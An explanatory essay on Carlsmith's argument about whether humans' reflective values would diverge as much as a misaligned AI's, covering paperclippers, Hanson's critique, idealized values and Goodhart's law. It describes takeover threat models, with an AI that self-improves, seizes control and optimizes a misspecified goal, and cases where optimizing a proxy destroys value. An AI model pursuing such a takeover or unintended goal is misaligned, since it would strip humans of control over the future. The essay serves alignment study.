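# Whether humans' idealized values would diverge as much as a misaligned AI's

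## The question, and the argument that raises it

An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intend, and misaligned if it pursues goals they did not intend and would reject. Many researchers fear that a misaligned AI far more capable than people would take control of the future. A common argument holds that this future would be worth almost nothing to us even if the AI's values were only slightly wrong. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why the argument does not apply to other people too, since their values may also differ from one's own, even after long reflection. If it does apply, a future shaped by someone else's ideals could be about as bad, by one's own standards, as one shaped by a misaligned AI. People who worry about misaligned AI usually think the future would be enormously better with aligned AI than with misaligned AI. How much better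 it would be depends partly on whether the argument applies to people.

### The paperclipper

The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, or paperclipper, an imagined superintelligent AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice toward people, but it would use the matter in their bodies if that yielded more paperclips.

The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A clever enough paperclipper will notice that its factories waste steel and fix them. But this skill gives it no way to notice that paperclips are a silly thing to want, because wanting them is not a mistake about how to achieve a goal.

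Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did most to shape this way of thinking, illustrates the point with boredom. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the human appetite for novelty is a particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, and that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as it served their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. He is answering an imagined objector who thinks any superintelligence would see that repeating one experience forever is pointless.

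"Paperclips" has since taken on a broader meaning. In the same essay, Yudkowsky predicts "a universe tiled with paperclips" if human values stop shaping the future, and he uses the phrase for any outcome that is pointless by human standards. A strange future need not be pointless, and the good outcome he pictures is a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share. In the extended sense, then, a paperclipper is any agent whose ideal future is worth about nothing by one's own values. The term is therefore relative, and people who want a flourishing humanity are paperclippers by the original paperclipper's values.

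In Yudkowsky's main scenario, a single AI "fooms", meaning that it improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon surpasses everything else on Earth. Along the way it resolves the contradictions among its motives until they form a consistent utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. Then it takes over and rearranges all the matter and energy it can reach into whatever configuration scores highest. Nobody is left who could correct it, so the outcome depends on its utility function. To be safe in that position, an AI would have to be what Yudkowsky, quoted by Carlsmith, calls a "Sovereign which wants exactly what we extrapolated-want", meaning what we would want if we knew more and had thought better. The other option Yudkowsky describes is an AI that doesn't want exactly what we want but somehow refrains from taking over.

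### Hanson's challenge

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks that people who fear misaligned AI are worried about something that is true of the future in general. "But even ignoring AI, our default future was never going to be aligned", he wrote in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023). He assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, and that their cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at a pace that roughly follows technological and economic change. He also assumes that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon hold values very unlike ours, perhaps soon enough that we will still be around, and weaker than they are.

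Hanson compares this ordinary future with the foom scenario and finds three differences. First, the AI comes from metal and mathematics, while human descendants come from biology and parenting, and he doubts that this can matter much. Second, the AI changes faster, which he finds implausible. He takes more seriously the third difference, that a single AI is less likely than a world of agents to respect the property of obsolete humans, who might otherwise retire on their investments. But he calls even that hope "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. Most people who responded to him said they feared unaligned AI far more than unaligned humans, because they assumed that even unaligned humans would keep much more in common with us. Hanson added that they offered little reason for this.

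He also argues, in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), that most of what people pass on to later generations is now culture, not DNA, and that AI developers are passing on things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty to their systems. He concludes that AIs are our descendants and that treating them as invading aliens is a mistake. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes fear of AIs partly to prejudice and partly to a dread of change, and asks why people are so willing to "other" them.

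Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned Hanson about whether human values have moved as far as he says. Hanson replied by listing areas where values had changed, including gender, family, work and religion.

Carlsmith responded to Hanson in an essay of 9 January 2024, two days before *An even deeper atheism*. He splits Hanson's case into two claims, that AIs will be more like us than the pessimists expect and that future humans will be less like us. He finds the first under-argued, because training an AI to fit into a human economy does not establish that it has anything like human values. The second interests him more. A common reassurance about it is that values change because people reason better. On this view, Aristotle would have rejected slavery if someone had explained to him why it is wrong, so abolition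 served values he would have held on reflection. Hanson's account undercuts this reassurance, because it attributes most of the change to competition, accident and technology, and little to reasoning. Hanson offered his point as a reason to relax about AI, but Carlsmith replies that someone who accepts it could end up worrying about people too, since anyone who cares about the future would then have grounds to steer the values of future *people* as well as those of AIs. That prospect makes Carlsmith uneasy, and he thinks the unease deserves attention.

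In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI's makers cannot infer much from its training about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson continued his criticism in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), objecting that such arguments "prove way too much" because they apply to any descendants, including human ones, whom selection or training has changed. A reply beneath the original post compares such change to engine design. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a working engine, but a competent engineer can still alter the blueprint without ruining it. By that comparison, unguided drift is dangerous, but informed changes by well-intentioned people may be safe.

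### The argument in steps

Hanson compares the values of people today with those of their descendants, while *An even deeper atheism* compares the values of people today with each other's. Its title plays on "deep atheism", Carlsmith's name for a basic mistrust of both nature and intelligence on its own. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, describes it as a "fundamental stance of distrust toward the universe". Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith treats as the model deep atheist, still puts some trust in human hearts, whereas the deeper atheist trusts only his own.

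Carlsmith gives the argument in running prose. In numbered form it goes like this, with "me" standing for whoever is working through it:

1. Agents optimizing hard for their values on reflection will shape the future.
2. A future optimized for values even slightly unlike mine is worth about nothing to me.
3. Other people's values on reflection will differ from mine at least slightly.
4. So other people are paperclippers relative to me.
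5. So the contrast between aligned and unaligned futures shrinks.

An agent's values on reflection, or idealized values, are what it would value after some improving process, such as learning all the relevant facts and resolving its inner conflicts. Some of people's current disagreement comes from ignorance or confusion that reflection might clear up. Premise 3 is that some disagreement would remain even after reflection.

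Premise 2 is the claim that value is fragile. Its usual theoretical backing is extremal Goodhart, the idea that two measures which agree in ordinary cases can diverge under extreme optimization. This idea isn't specific to AIs, and it sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ. Carlsmith focuses on this generality, which raises the question of how many humans' values would fail by the same argument. The answer depends on premises 2 and 3 together, because the more fragile value is, the less people need to differ for the conclusion to follow.

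Yudkowsky's own examples show that the argument easily extends to humans. Two of the futures he counts as worthless are an endless replay of one perfect experience and a world of people in experience machines who only feel as if they are making discoveries and finding love. Carlsmith points out that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, endorse values on which such futures would be fine. If these friends would still endorse those values on reflection, they are paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

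Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, gives a similar case in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024). A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a Christian may work together today to reduce poverty. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. The page uses the case to argue that AI is dangerous because of the people it empowers. It lists one counterargument, that humans might substantially agree after extensive reflection, which amounts to denying premise 3.

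The step from 4 to 5 depends on the fact that an AI is always aligned *with* someone. Suppose engineers solve the technical problem and build a superintelligence that faithfully carries out someone else's idealized values. By step 4, the future it makes is worth about nothing to me, just as a misaligned AI's would be. Only an AI aligned with me would make the future valuable to me. The contrast between aligned and misaligned AI shrinks but does not vanish, partly because of that exception and partly because the argument concerns only how good the far future is, not whether an AI kills the people now alive.

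Moral anti-realism is used to support premise 3. Moral realism holds that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone values, and anti-realism denies it. If such facts exist and careful reflection tends to find them, two people who reflect well will tend to reach the same conclusions, much as two people counting the same coins do. Without such facts, something else would have to bring them to agree. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, makes this point about AIs. He says that false beliefs get corrected when their predictions fail, whereas utility functions have "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that there are many different sets of values an agent could think through and keep. Soares adds that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of poorly integrated parts, and that what they end up pursuing will depend on the details of how they sort themselves out. Carlsmith responds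 that human minds look like this too. He grants that two people start out closer together than a person and an AI, perhaps much closer, but asks how close they would have to be for their values to converge.

The argument also applies to the person making it. My values next year will differ a little from my values today, because I will have read a book, fallen in love, or had indigestion. By premise 2, that difference is enough to make my future self a paperclipper as well, so the only safe dictator is me at this moment. Carlsmith plays this for comedy, with the moment always passing before anyone can seize power, but it does show that little in the premises would stop the argument from going this far.

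Carlsmith explores the argument without endorsing it, and he says that its extreme conclusion is not Yudkowsky's view either. He thinks "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips", both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live. He also thinks that the premises can be questioned or complicated in many ways, and that a further empirical claim, such as that human values converge to some degree on reflection, could soften the result. But he does assert that the premises have a momentum, which the essay that followed describes as a drift towards calling more and more agents "misaligned". He defines the word there as "not-to-be-trusted to optimize the universe hard" by their own values on reflection. Anyone who accepts the usual case against misaligned AI and wants to exempt other people has to explain where that drift stops.

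### Relative value

"Paperclipper" sounds like a yes-or-no label, but Carlsmith's own phrase is "how-much-of-a-paperclipper, relative to whom", and a scale makes that easier to discuss. Take an agent $A$ whose values on reflection give each possible future $f$ a score $U_A(f)$. The relative value of $f$ for $A$ is

$$V_A(f) = \frac{U_A(f) - U_A(\text{paperclips})}{U_A(\text{best}) - U_A(\text{paperclips})}$$

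where "paperclips" is a universe of paperclips and "best" is the best future that $A$ could achieve. The first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The subtraction and division are there because a utility function has no natural zero or unit, any more than temperature has to come in Celsius. On the usual understanding of utility, a relative value of 0.3 means that $A$ would be indifferent between getting that future for certain and taking a gamble with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of paperclips. Scores below 0 are possible too, since a universe full of suffering is worse than a universe full of stationery.

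Now let $V_A(B)$ be the relative value, for $A$, of the future that another agent $B$ would build with complete control. Step 4 is the claim that $V_A(B)$ is close to 0 whenever $A$ and $B$ are different people. The contrast in step 5 is the difference between that value and the value when $B$ is a misaligned AI. To use invented figures, if another person's ideal future scores 0.6 for me and the AI's scores 0.01, it matters enormously which of them gets control. If the person's scores 0.02 instead, it hardly matters. Other people's values differ from mine in both cases, so the question has to be how much they differ.

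On this scale, one person can be a paperclipper relative to another without the reverse being true. Suppose Ann cares only about how happy people feel, while Ben wants them to be happy and also in touch with reality. Ben's ideal future contains a great deal of happiness, so Ann may score it at 0.7. Ann's ideal future might consist entirely of experience machines, and Ben may score that near 0, which would make Ann a paperclipper relative to him.

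Carlsmith is wary of dwelling on these numbers, for people or for AIs, because they concern how someone would do as absolute ruler of the universe. He would rather ask how to keep power balanced so that nobody becomes one.

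## What a person's values on reflection are

The scale of relative value uses a function, $U_A$, that scores futures by an agent's values on reflection. Applying the scale to people assumes that each person has one such function, or something close to it. Carlsmith doubted this in an earlier essay, *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). If he is right, it is harder to say how far apart two people's values are, and harder for anyone to exempt themselves from the argument.

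### Idealizing subjectivism

The view behind the phrase "values on reflection" is idealizing subjectivism. Carlsmith defines it as the view that a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes toward it (such as desires, commitments or plans) after some idealizing procedure. The procedure might involve learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, becoming consistent, or arguing things out with many copies of oneself. "Relative to an agent" means that the value gives that agent, and perhaps no one else, reasons to act.

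The word "because" separates this view from realism. A realist can agree that a fully informed person would value pleasure, since she may think such a person would know that pleasure is good. But she thinks the idealized person discovers this value, whereas the subjectivist thinks the idealized person's attitude makes pleasure valuable for the actual person.

Idealizing subjectivism explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if no values exist independently of them. Carlsmith gives eight cases, including these:

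- Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot that mischievous aliens built, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about it in this way.
- Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't.
- Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last.

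A theory on which whatever people now want is good for them would find no mistake in any of this.

The three cases differ in how much the facts can settle. Alfred wanted a conscious animal to be happy, and he learns that he doesn't have one, but his goal stays the same. Harriet has two conflicting desires and already knows the facts about both. Giovanni has three beliefs that can't all be true, and no further fact about suits or children determines which he should give up. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism is appealing partly because of cases like Alfred's, where idealizing only helps people get what they already want. It is harder to work out what someone with conflicting motives wants in the first place.

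### Why a paperclipper needs no idealizing

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, a paperclip-maximizing robot whose programmers wrote its goal into a particular slot in its design. Clippy's behavior is evidence of its goal, but the goal is there in the slot whatever Clippy does. Its designers could make it far more knowledgeable and intelligent, then read the slot to check that the goal hadn't changed. Anyone who wants to know what is valuable relative to Clippy can read the slot too, and has no need to ask what an idealized Clippy would want. (Real AIs may be less tidy. Soares, as the previous section described, expects the first artificial minds to be tangles as well.)

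People have no separate slot for their values, as Clippy does. Their beliefs, desires, habits and ways of deciding are mixed together, and anyone trying to extract a set of values from the mixture has to make choices, such as what to do when a person says different things at different times. A person's equivalent of Clippy's slot is the output of the idealizing procedure. Requiring the procedure to leave the person's values unchanged is therefore impossible, because there is no definite set of values until it has run.

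But some procedures clearly shouldn't count as reflection. With enough rewiring, a neurosurgeon could turn anyone into an agent that wants only to eat bricks, and nobody would say the patient had valued this all along. Carlsmith considers whether the standard that separates reflection from rewiring could ignore the person's own attitudes, or depend on the attitudes they actually have or on those they would have if idealized.

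### All the facts

Full information is the best candidate for a standard that ignores the person's attitudes, and philosophers have long worked on it. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), analyzed moral claims as claims about how any ideal observer would react. According to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because including it would have made the definition circular. The philosopher Jason Kawall explains that on theories of this kind, the observer's approval makes an action right, rather than just being a reliable sign that it is right.

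Full-information accounts of a person's good replace Firth's observer, who is the same for everyone, with a better-informed version of that person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, summarizes these accounts as holding that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, both intellectually and imaginatively.

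In *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper from a 1989 symposium, David Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance with it. Harriet desires her co-worker's suffering but doesn't desire to desire it, so by this test she doesn't value it even now.

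The definition doesn't specify who "we" are. This may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and Nolan notes that in the limiting case, someone who talks about what is valuable speaks only for himself. That is the extreme version of premise 3 of the argument. Lewis denied that his theory implies that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he conceded that it "comes too close for comfort". At the same symposium, Michael Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, instead tied rightness to the desires that all rational creatures would have if they reasoned by valid principles. If such principles exist, everyone would reach the same end point.

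In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles a subjectivist to idealize a person's desires. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch, he argued, because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first, unless the subjectivist secretly believes there is a right answer for them to match.

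Sobel (2009) replied on behalf of subjectivism about well-being in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Someone finding out which flavor of ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between tastes and vary the order. These precautions help because they show her what each flavor is like, and we can see that without knowing her favorite in advance. Idealizing likewise shows a person what a marriage or a career would be like, and facts of this kind are not facts about what is good. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would have.

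Sobel's reply works well for matters of taste, since it explains why tasting pineapple should count for more than guessing about it. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey has since argued that subjectivism does require idealizing, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

It helps Harriet less, because even though she can accurately predict her co-worker's failure, she still has to decide which of her desires to side with.

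A perfect forecast may also be impossible, because what people learn first changes what they can learn later. Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that nobody could compare all their possible first kisses, since after a few a person can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never had one.

Rosati doubted that a person's fully informed self has any authority over her actual self. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argued that full-information accounts mishandle the question of what kind of person to be because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be among her motives.

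Carlsmith illustrates the worry with Galaxy Joe, a version of himself who has a brain the size of a galaxy and knows everything. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny, intricate mirrors. He says this is a bit like happiness, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. The actual Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that a human brain can't grasp, or his values may have become as alien to the actual Joe as a paperclipper's. Nobody deciding whether to put down a sick dog would consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog, and Carlsmith asks what makes people different.

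Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Full information seems to include reading it. She now considers the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would consider it an insight. Or suppose that people who spend time in bliss-inducing experience machines come to see bliss as the highest good. Yudkowsky counts a future of experience machines as worthless, while some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with one. An afternoon in a machine might be enough to move someone from the first view to the second.

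A rule that disqualifies any influence that would have worked whatever its content might exclude a hypnotic pattern of pixels. But it could also exclude the influence of a hometown, since people become attached to theirs in much the same way, and it would not exclude the novel, which works because of what it contains.

### Letting the person decide

Perhaps the person's actual attitudes should determine the procedure. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a powerful AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Part of the standard is what you would want if you were "more the person you wished you were". On this approach, Harriet's idealized values exclude her sadistic desire because she wishes to be rid of it.

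But people disagree with themselves about procedures as well as goals. Someone torn between trusting her intuitions and trusting simple principles can't resolve the conflict by using her preferred method, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the disagreement by voting under the best rule. Her answer might also depend on the weather, her breakfast or the last book she read. It also isn't obvious why a desire about desires should outrank the desire it is about, since she has both and calling one "higher" doesn't show that it should take priority.

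This approach also means that she can't be wrong about which procedure to choose. Some people would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs and kept them ignorant forever. Others would willingly look at the hypnotic pixels. Objecting that they wouldn't choose this if they were wiser appeals to their *idealized* attitudes, and we would then have to say which idealization we mean.

Defining a person's values on reflection requires choosing an idealization procedure, and it is circular to pick the one they would choose if idealized. Requiring that the procedure win the approval of the person it produces doesn't rule out brainwashing, since someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may well describe the experience as seeing the light. Adding more checks doesn't help much. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and ten more check every step, the person can still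 ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

### The spread within one person

Different procedures for reflection might all lead a person to roughly the same values, and nobody has run the experiment. But ordinary life gives some reason to expect path dependence, meaning that the end point varies with the order or circumstances of reflection. Carlsmith imagines meeting someone who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moving to Delaware with her, and ending up reading Seneca among libertarians. Even a calm setting could influence the result. One reader of his essay pointed out that an ideal place for reflection, with the outside world paused, would have no poverty to relieve or emergencies to respond to, so people there may be less likely to build their lives around preventing suffering.

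If one person has several possible end points, the distance between two people has no single size. Let $p_A(i)$ be the chance that Ann's reflection ends with values $i$, and let $V_i(j)$ be the relative value, by values $i$, of the future that an agent with values $j$ would build. Imagine that Ann reflects twice, independently, and that the first Ann scores the future the second one builds. Her average score is

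$$W_A = \sum_i \sum_j p_A(i)\,p_A(j)\,V_i(j)$$

If Ben builds the future instead, the average is

$$W_{AB} = \sum_i \sum_k p_A(i)\,p_B(k)\,V_i(k)$$

Ann loses $W_A - W_{AB}$ because Ben is a different person. This loss is smaller than $1 - W_{AB}$ whenever her own reflection could lead her to more than one set of values.

For example, suppose Ann ends up caring only about felt happiness if she tries an experience machine early in her reflection, but also about contact with reality if she tries it late. Suppose the same is true of Ben, and that each order is equally likely. With invented scores:

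| Scored by | Ann's future (early) | Ann's future (late) | Ben's future (early) | Ben's future (late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (early) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ann (late) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Here $W_A$ is about 0.69 and $W_{AB}$ about 0.61. Ann loses 0.31 to chance differences in how her own reflection goes, and only 0.08 more because Ben is a different person. With a misaligned AI whose future scored 0.01 by both sets of her values, she would lose 0.68 more than she does to her own reflection. These averages combine scores from different scales, so they are a rough guide at best. They also depend on which procedures count as reflection. If brainwashing counted, everyone's values on reflection would vary enormously.

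Path dependence also weakens the exception in step 5, that an AI aligned with me would still make the future valuable to me. If premise 2 is right about how fragile value is, $V_i(j)$ is close to 0 whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. With ten equally likely end points, $W_A$ is only about 0.1. An AI that carried out my values on reflection would have to pick one of the ten, and the other nine versions of me would value the result about as little as paperclips.

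### Later selves

The same reasoning applies to one person over time. As the previous section described, premise 2 implies that even indigestion would make my values next year as different from my present values as a paperclip maximizer's are, so only my present self would be a safe dictator.

A defender of premise 2 can accept this conclusion and say that no version of me should be optimizing galaxies. Hardly anyone fears becoming next year's self, which seems to count against the premise, but people formed that attitude in ordinary life, where nobody rearranges galaxies, and the premise is about extreme optimization. The extension does show that anyone who holds premise 2 without limit has to apply it to themselves, and that making an exception for next year's self requires a reason that doesn't also cover a close friend.

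Counting only my present self's values as mine doesn't even protect those values. A change in my desires matters here only if it changes the values I would reach on reflection. If I would reach the same values with or without the indigestion, my later self is no threat. If indigestion can change the result, my present self already has several possible end points, and I wouldn't know which to aim for even if I seized power today. Carlsmith notes that anti-realists have to tolerate some path dependence anyway, since in some possible worlds they would have ended up caring about paperclips.

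Some of this indeterminacy may be harmless, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs baldness requires. Few of my plausible idealized selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so doing either would be a mistake for me however the details turn out. I might also reasonably prefer the world that any of them would build to the one I would build now without further thought. This agreement is very useful for deciding what to avoid, but less useful if value is fragile, because idealized selves that agree on what to avoid could still fill the galaxies with different things.

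Carlsmith responds by treating idealized selves as advisors. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. On this view, people partly choose their values at every stage of reflection, so premise 3 is partly a prediction about what they will choose. The reader who raised the point about a paused world added that deferring to reflection has drawbacks as well as benefits, because people with firm convictions could lose something they think worth fighting for.

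Another reader, replying to *An even deeper atheism*, didn't trust even their present self with unlimited power. They wrote that power corrupts, and that they knew of no way to reflect well except among peers with roughly equal power. A dictator would have no such peers. Taking power is also an event, like reading the novel or entering the machine, that could change the values the dictator took power to protect.

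## Whether a small difference in values is enough to ruin a future

Premise 2 of the argument is that a future optimized for values even slightly unlike mine is worth about nothing to me. Whether this is true depends on which differences count as slight. Two people might agree about every choice they have ever faced and still want to use a galaxy in incompatible ways, while people who disagree a little about everything might be almost satisfied with each other's ideal futures.

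### One value missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have every part of human value except one. Leaving out boredom gives the endless replay described earlier, and leaving out contact with reality gives the experience machines. His third example leaves out consciousness. That mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, so he considers its future worthless too, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

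His claim there is weaker than premise 2. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, and he claims only that more than one possible blow would. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the things whose loss would damage the future most. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, we might even want to be friends with it. If so, values could differ from ours in many ways without ruining the future.

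Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He imagines a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that if someone began to mutate it, the value created by an AI that followed it would fall off rapidly. That would make value fragile to almost any kind of change. Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways of being slightly different, since each deletes a value completely. Imagining a mind that got bored half as easily as people do would be a different test.

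### How a correlation breaks down

The theoretical case for the broader claim comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which can illustrate all four:

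- **Regressional:** Height and skill correlate imperfectly, so the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional as players than they are tall.
- **Extremal:** The very tallest people alive may have medical conditions that make running painful. At that height, the usual relationship between height and skill no longer holds.
- **Causal:** Putting players in platform shoes makes them taller and no better.
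- **Adversarial:** Candidates who know the rule turn up in platform shoes.

Extremal Goodhart is the type that could destroy all value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. The measure may have been only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and its error grows farther from that stretch. Or the underlying process may change at some threshold, as the relationship between altitude and wind speed does above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

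Applied to two people's values, the argument goes like this:

1. Across familiar outcomes, my values and Ben's rise and fall together.
2. With enormous power, Ben searches a far larger range of outcomes and picks the one that scores highest by his values.
3. Across that larger range the correlation is gone, so learning that an outcome is Ben's favorite tells me nothing about how good it is by mine.
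4. I should therefore expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing to me.

Step 3 assumes that the correlation breaks down. Carlsmith, who gives a version of this argument, says it needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens.

### Three small differences

Suppose Ann's and Ben's scores never differ by more than some amount $e$ on any possible outcome. Then Ben's favorite outcome can cost Ann at most $2e$ compared with her own favorite. If $a$ is Ann's favorite and $b$ is Ben's, the proof takes one line:

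$$U_A(b) \ge U_B(b) - e \ge U_B(a) - e \ge U_A(a) - 2e$$

The outer steps use the limit on how far the scores differ, and the middle step holds because Ben likes $b$ at least as much as $a$.

For example, suppose one unit of resources can be divided between $x$ and $y$. Ann's score is $x + 0.99y$ and Ben's is $0.99x + y$. Ann would spend everything on $x$ and Ben would spend everything on $y$, so their ideal futures have nothing in common. But Ben's ideal future scores 0.99 for Ann, out of a possible 1, so two futures can look completely different and still be almost equally good by Ann's values.

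The guarantee holds only if the limit covers every possible outcome, including ones nobody has thought of. For AI systems, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error with a known limit across all feasible outcomes from one that looks small on tested examples but may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches.

If Ann's score is instead the product $xyz$ and Ben's is $xy$, Ann would put a third of the unit into each ingredient. Ben would put half into $x$, half into $y$ and nothing into $z$, which gives Ann a score of 0. They may never have noticed that they disagree, because as long as $z$ stays at a positive constant, Ann's score is Ben's multiplied by that constant, and they rank every option in the same order. If $z$ is something like consciousness, which nobody has ever been able to remove from a civilization, a lifetime of agreement with Ann would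 be little evidence that Ben cares about it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each of which uses up limited resources, and a robot optimizes a score that includes only some of those attributes. If the world settles into a final state, the robot has driven every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level, because otherwise it could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

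This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. A further theorem gives conditions under which it must be a disaster. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction has to make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute has to be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any incomplete score then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. In the paper's example, a company wants ad revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but its recommender system optimizes only two of these. Whichever two the company picks, it eventually ends up worse off than when it started.

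How much Ann loses when Ben leaves out an ingredient depends on how the ingredients combine. If Ann's score were $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} + \sqrt{z}$ and Ben's were $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, Ben would spend nothing on $z$, but Ann would keep about 82% of her best score. When the scores are products instead, she gets nothing, because every ingredient is indispensable. She loses less if Ben gives $z$ even a little weight. If his score is $xyz^{0.1}$, he spends about 5% of the unit on $z$, and Ann, whose score is still $xyz$, keeps about 29% of her best.

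In the last example, Ann's and Ben's scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and Ben picks the best of a million options by his own score. On average, his choice is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean by his score and $0.9 \times 4.9$, or about 4.4, by Ann's. Her own favorite would average about 4.9, and an option at 4.4 would rank around sixth in the million for her. She loses only a tenth of what she could have had, and that fraction is the same with a trillion options. This kind of loss is called regressional Goodhart, and in this example it stays mild even under very hard optimization.

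### Heavy tails

The last example depends heavily on the bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare, but much more common than in a bell curve. Wealth is a standard case. If a hundred people in a room have a total of fifty billion dollars, it is far more likely that one person has almost all of it than that each has half a billion.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the true goal plus an independent discrepancy. When both are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades extremely slowly as the selection narrows. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, optimizing the measure too hard makes things worse. They estimate that in that case, with a correlation of 0.9, one can safely narrow the choice only to about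 the top 49% of options. Picking safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems that bear on step 3. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. Carlsmith's comparison with a random outcome is correct in that case. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true value has no ceiling, the average true value rises without limit.

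Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence. With normal distributions, the goal keeps rising with the measure as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Their formula gives the same nine-tenths for Ann and Ben. But the correlation among the top options still shrinks toward zero, a combination they call benign. Ann and Ben could disagree about how to rank nearly all of the best futures and still both be delighted with any of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which optimizing the measure drives the goal to its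 minimum.

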